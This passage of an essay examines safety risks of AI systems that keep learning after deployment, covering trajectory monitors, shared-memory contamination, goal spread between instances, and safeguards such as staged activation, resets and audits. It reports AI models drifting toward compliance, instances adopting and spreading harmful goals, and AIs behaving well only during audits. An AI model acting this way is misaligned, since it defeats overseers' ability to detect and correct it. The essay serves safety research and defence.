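A provider tests its model before release, but a customer whose AI has been learning for six months is using a different system from the one tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and they are often telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, it learns that giving in usually works out well, so it refuses less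 often than it did in the original tests, although nobody has attacked it. The tests would need repeating, and Chan warns that many methods for aligning models also assume a single model that doesn't change.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study how an AI changes as it learns. They describe an AI by its behavioural profile, meaning what it can do and tends to do. Current tests measure this profile at release. Evaluators should also ask which profiles the AI could reach, how likely each is, and which one a particular customer's AI is heading towards.

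Under their proposal, evaluators would put many copies of the AI through long periods of simulated work before release, with simulated users who react to what it does. Every so often, they would pause the copies' learning and test them. They would use records of the work and the tests to train a monitor that predicts how an AI's behaviour will change, based on its current state and the work it is about to do. After release, the monitor could give a warning before the AI became dangerous.

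Pacchiardi and colleagues see two ways this could fail. First, small differences between AIs might grow quickly, as they do in the weather. If the gap between two copies doubled every week, a difference of 0.1% would exceed 100% after ten weeks, and no monitor could predict that far ahead. Second, an AI might have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations, so no number of good runs can prove that there isn't a bad pattern. After 300 clean runs, for example, the true failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 100 failures among 10,000 customers.

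They don't know how common these problems are and recommend testing the memory systems already in use to find out. They also suggest that developers make systems easier to predict, for instance by limiting how much an AI can learn before someone tests it again. They present no experiments, so it's unclear whether useful monitors are possible. Isolation makes monitoring harder because the monitor needs access to what the AI has learned and what it is working on. The monitor would probably have to run inside each customer's tenant and send out only warnings.

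### One customer's bad data

Pooling adds the risk that a mistake in one place affects everyone. If the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation had written to a memory that many shops shared, one high rating could have changed how all of them handled refunds. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits reached Cursor's users in much the same way, though the habit came from a flawed reward rather than one customer's data.

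*MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents with contaminated memories, gives the example of a user who says caffeine relieves headaches. The agent may save this as general advice. The note could be harmless in that user's own memory, but in a shared memory it could reach someone who should avoid caffeine.

How much one customer's error affects the others depends on how the provider pools what the AIs learn. Averaging weights across 1,000 customers shrinks an accidental error to a thousandth of its size, while a shared memory can pass it on at full strength. Deliberate attacks are harder to dilute because an attacker can design a contribution to survive the merging.

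Shared tools may be riskier still. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When told to check whether each project was safe, it refused 69% of the time, which would still let almost a third through.

A shared memory can also lose good lessons. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a system that keeps whatever leads to successful work may discard warnings that matter only occasionally, leaving later agents with no record of them. Most of these results and arguments are about single agents, and there is little published evidence of one real customer's data harming others through an AI that learns.

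### Goals that spread

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries about a more deliberate risk, the spread of dangerous goals after deployment. Companies' risk reports often rely on tests of how well a model behaves before deployment. Redwood's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that they should also consider how this spread might happen.

The argument starts with an AI that behaves well almost all the time. In some rare situation, perhaps an unusually ambitious task, one instance adopts a harmful long-term goal. Pre-release tests are unlikely to include that situation. The instance has a reason to pass its goal on, since other instances that share it would help achieve it. An AI that becomes harmful this way may need less skill than one that deceives its developer throughout training and testing, because its goal doesn't exist until the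 tests are over.

Redwood Research thinks the spread of traits between conversations after release is the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developer in the near future. It still considers this quite unlikely for current models, which are bad at secrecy and long-term planning. It cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. That was a strange persona rather than a secret plan, but it shows that a trait can spread this way.

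Of the company reports that Redwood Research reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed such spread. Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos isn't good enough at making and hiding long-term plans. Redwood Research largely agrees but expects that this reassurance will soon no longer hold as models improve. It wants Anthropic to treat spread as a separate risk and to ask in its overall assessment whether the AI's motives would stay stable throughout deployment.

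Goals can spread between instances even if customers share nothing. A harmful goal could spread widely among a bank's 5,000 agents if they share one memory, and Redwood Research is mainly concerned with AIs that work inside AI companies. Suppose each affected instance passes the goal to R others. If R is 0.5, an outbreak reaches 1/(1 − 0.5), or two, instances on average. If R is 2, the tenth round affects more than 1,000 new instances, provided that many are within reach. Isolating customers limits the number within reach. The accountant's one agent has no others to pass a goal to, while pooling could connect it to the provider's whole fleet. Public text could still carry a goal between companies, as Grok's posts did, and subliminal learning could in principle do the same.

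### One shared model or thousands of variants

The best safety argument for pooling is that the provider has only one model to maintain. If it tests each model once a week, 1,000 separate customer models require 52,000 tests a year. A single shared model in their place requires only 52, so the provider can make each test much more thorough. It can also withdraw a bad version from every customer at once, as long as it has kept the previous one.

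In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 isolated customers had an unsafe AI in an average year. Suppose the shared model also has a 1% chance of becoming unsafe, but testing catches 90% of such failures before release. The chance of releasing an unsafe model is then 0.1%, and the average number of affected customers falls from ten to one. But a failure that gets through affects all 1,000 customers. Pooling therefore looks better than isolation for mistakes that people can correct, such as overgenerous refunds, and worse for harm that nobody can undo.

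The comparison may understate the risk of pooling, because the shared model learns from every customer. If each customer has a 1% chance of contributing something harmful, and one such contribution is enough to corrupt the model, the model will almost certainly be corrupted within a year unless testing prevents it. The comparison may also understate the risk of isolation, because AIs with the same base model and update rule may fail together even without pooling.

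Continual learning could make AI safer in some ways, with or without pooling. According to the LessWrong post, if an AI keeps its memories in ordinary language, people and monitoring software can read what it has learned. An AI with a good record of its past work could also explain its decisions better, if it's honest. Readable notes would probably have exposed the link between refunds and ratings. They would help less with the problem Zhao and colleagues found, because each note was harmless by itself.

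An AI that learns quickly might also be quick to learn better behavior. The post suggests that developers could correct new mistakes as they appear, and perhaps give an AI a little training in good character every day. But the evidence so far is discouraging. When Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Rao and colleagues found that apparently rapid recoveries from emergent misalignment mostly disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

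### Which safeguards reach which risks?

Staged activation is the best protection against customers' AIs all failing together. The provider turns learning on for perhaps 1% of customers, waits, and turns it on for more only if those customers' AIs behave well. This would probably catch a decline that begins early, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. It could miss a decline that takes a year to appear, and it offers little protection to a firm that has unusual incentives and wasn't in the first group.

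Limiting how far the weights can move from θ₀ should help with emergent misalignment and with the gradual decline of models that train themselves. It does nothing about notes, since the agents in the memory experiments became much less safe without any change to their weights. The provider could instead limit how many notes the agent reads at once, or tell the agent to treat them only as references. When Shao and colleagues gave that instruction, the refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

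Resetting an AI to the version the provider tested removes all the bad habits it has learned, along with everything useful. If the customer then lets it learn from the same records, it may learn the same habits again. Resets therefore seem more useful in an emergency than as routine. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a circuit breaker that pauses learning or undoes recent updates when a monitor raises an alarm.

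Repeated audits can catch more kinds of problem than the other safeguards, but they are expensive when every customer has a different AI. If ten of 1,000 customers' AIs have become unsafe for unrelated reasons, auditing 100 customers at random will find one of the ten on average. If all 1,000 have drifted in the same way, a single good audit could find the problem. An AI might also learn to recognise audits and behave well only during them. To prevent that, auditors can test a copy with learning turned off and then delete it.

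When AIs' learning is pooled, the provider can use a central gate, testing what customers' AIs have learned before merging it and testing the result again before anyone uses it. The provider should check notes together as well as one at a time, because a collection of harmless notes can still make an agent less safe. The gate covers only pooled learning, so it can't protect a customer from what its own AI learns.

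| Risk | Arises from | Safeguards most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| An AI adopts bad habits that its own customer rewards | Local learning | Audits inside the tenant, bounded updates |
| Ordinary work makes an AI less cautious | Both | Staged activation, audits, limits on notes |
| Tests from before release no longer describe the AI | Local learning; also pooling if the provider doesn't retest | Repeated audits, resets |
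| Many isolated AIs fail in the same way | Local learning with a shared base model and update rule | Simulated customers, staged activation |
| One customer's bad data harms other customers | Pooling | Central gate, return to the previous version |
| A harmful goal spreads inside one company | Local learning, if instances share memory or weights | Audits of what they share, resets |
| A harmful goal spreads between companies | Mainly pooling, though public text can also carry it | Central gate, audits |
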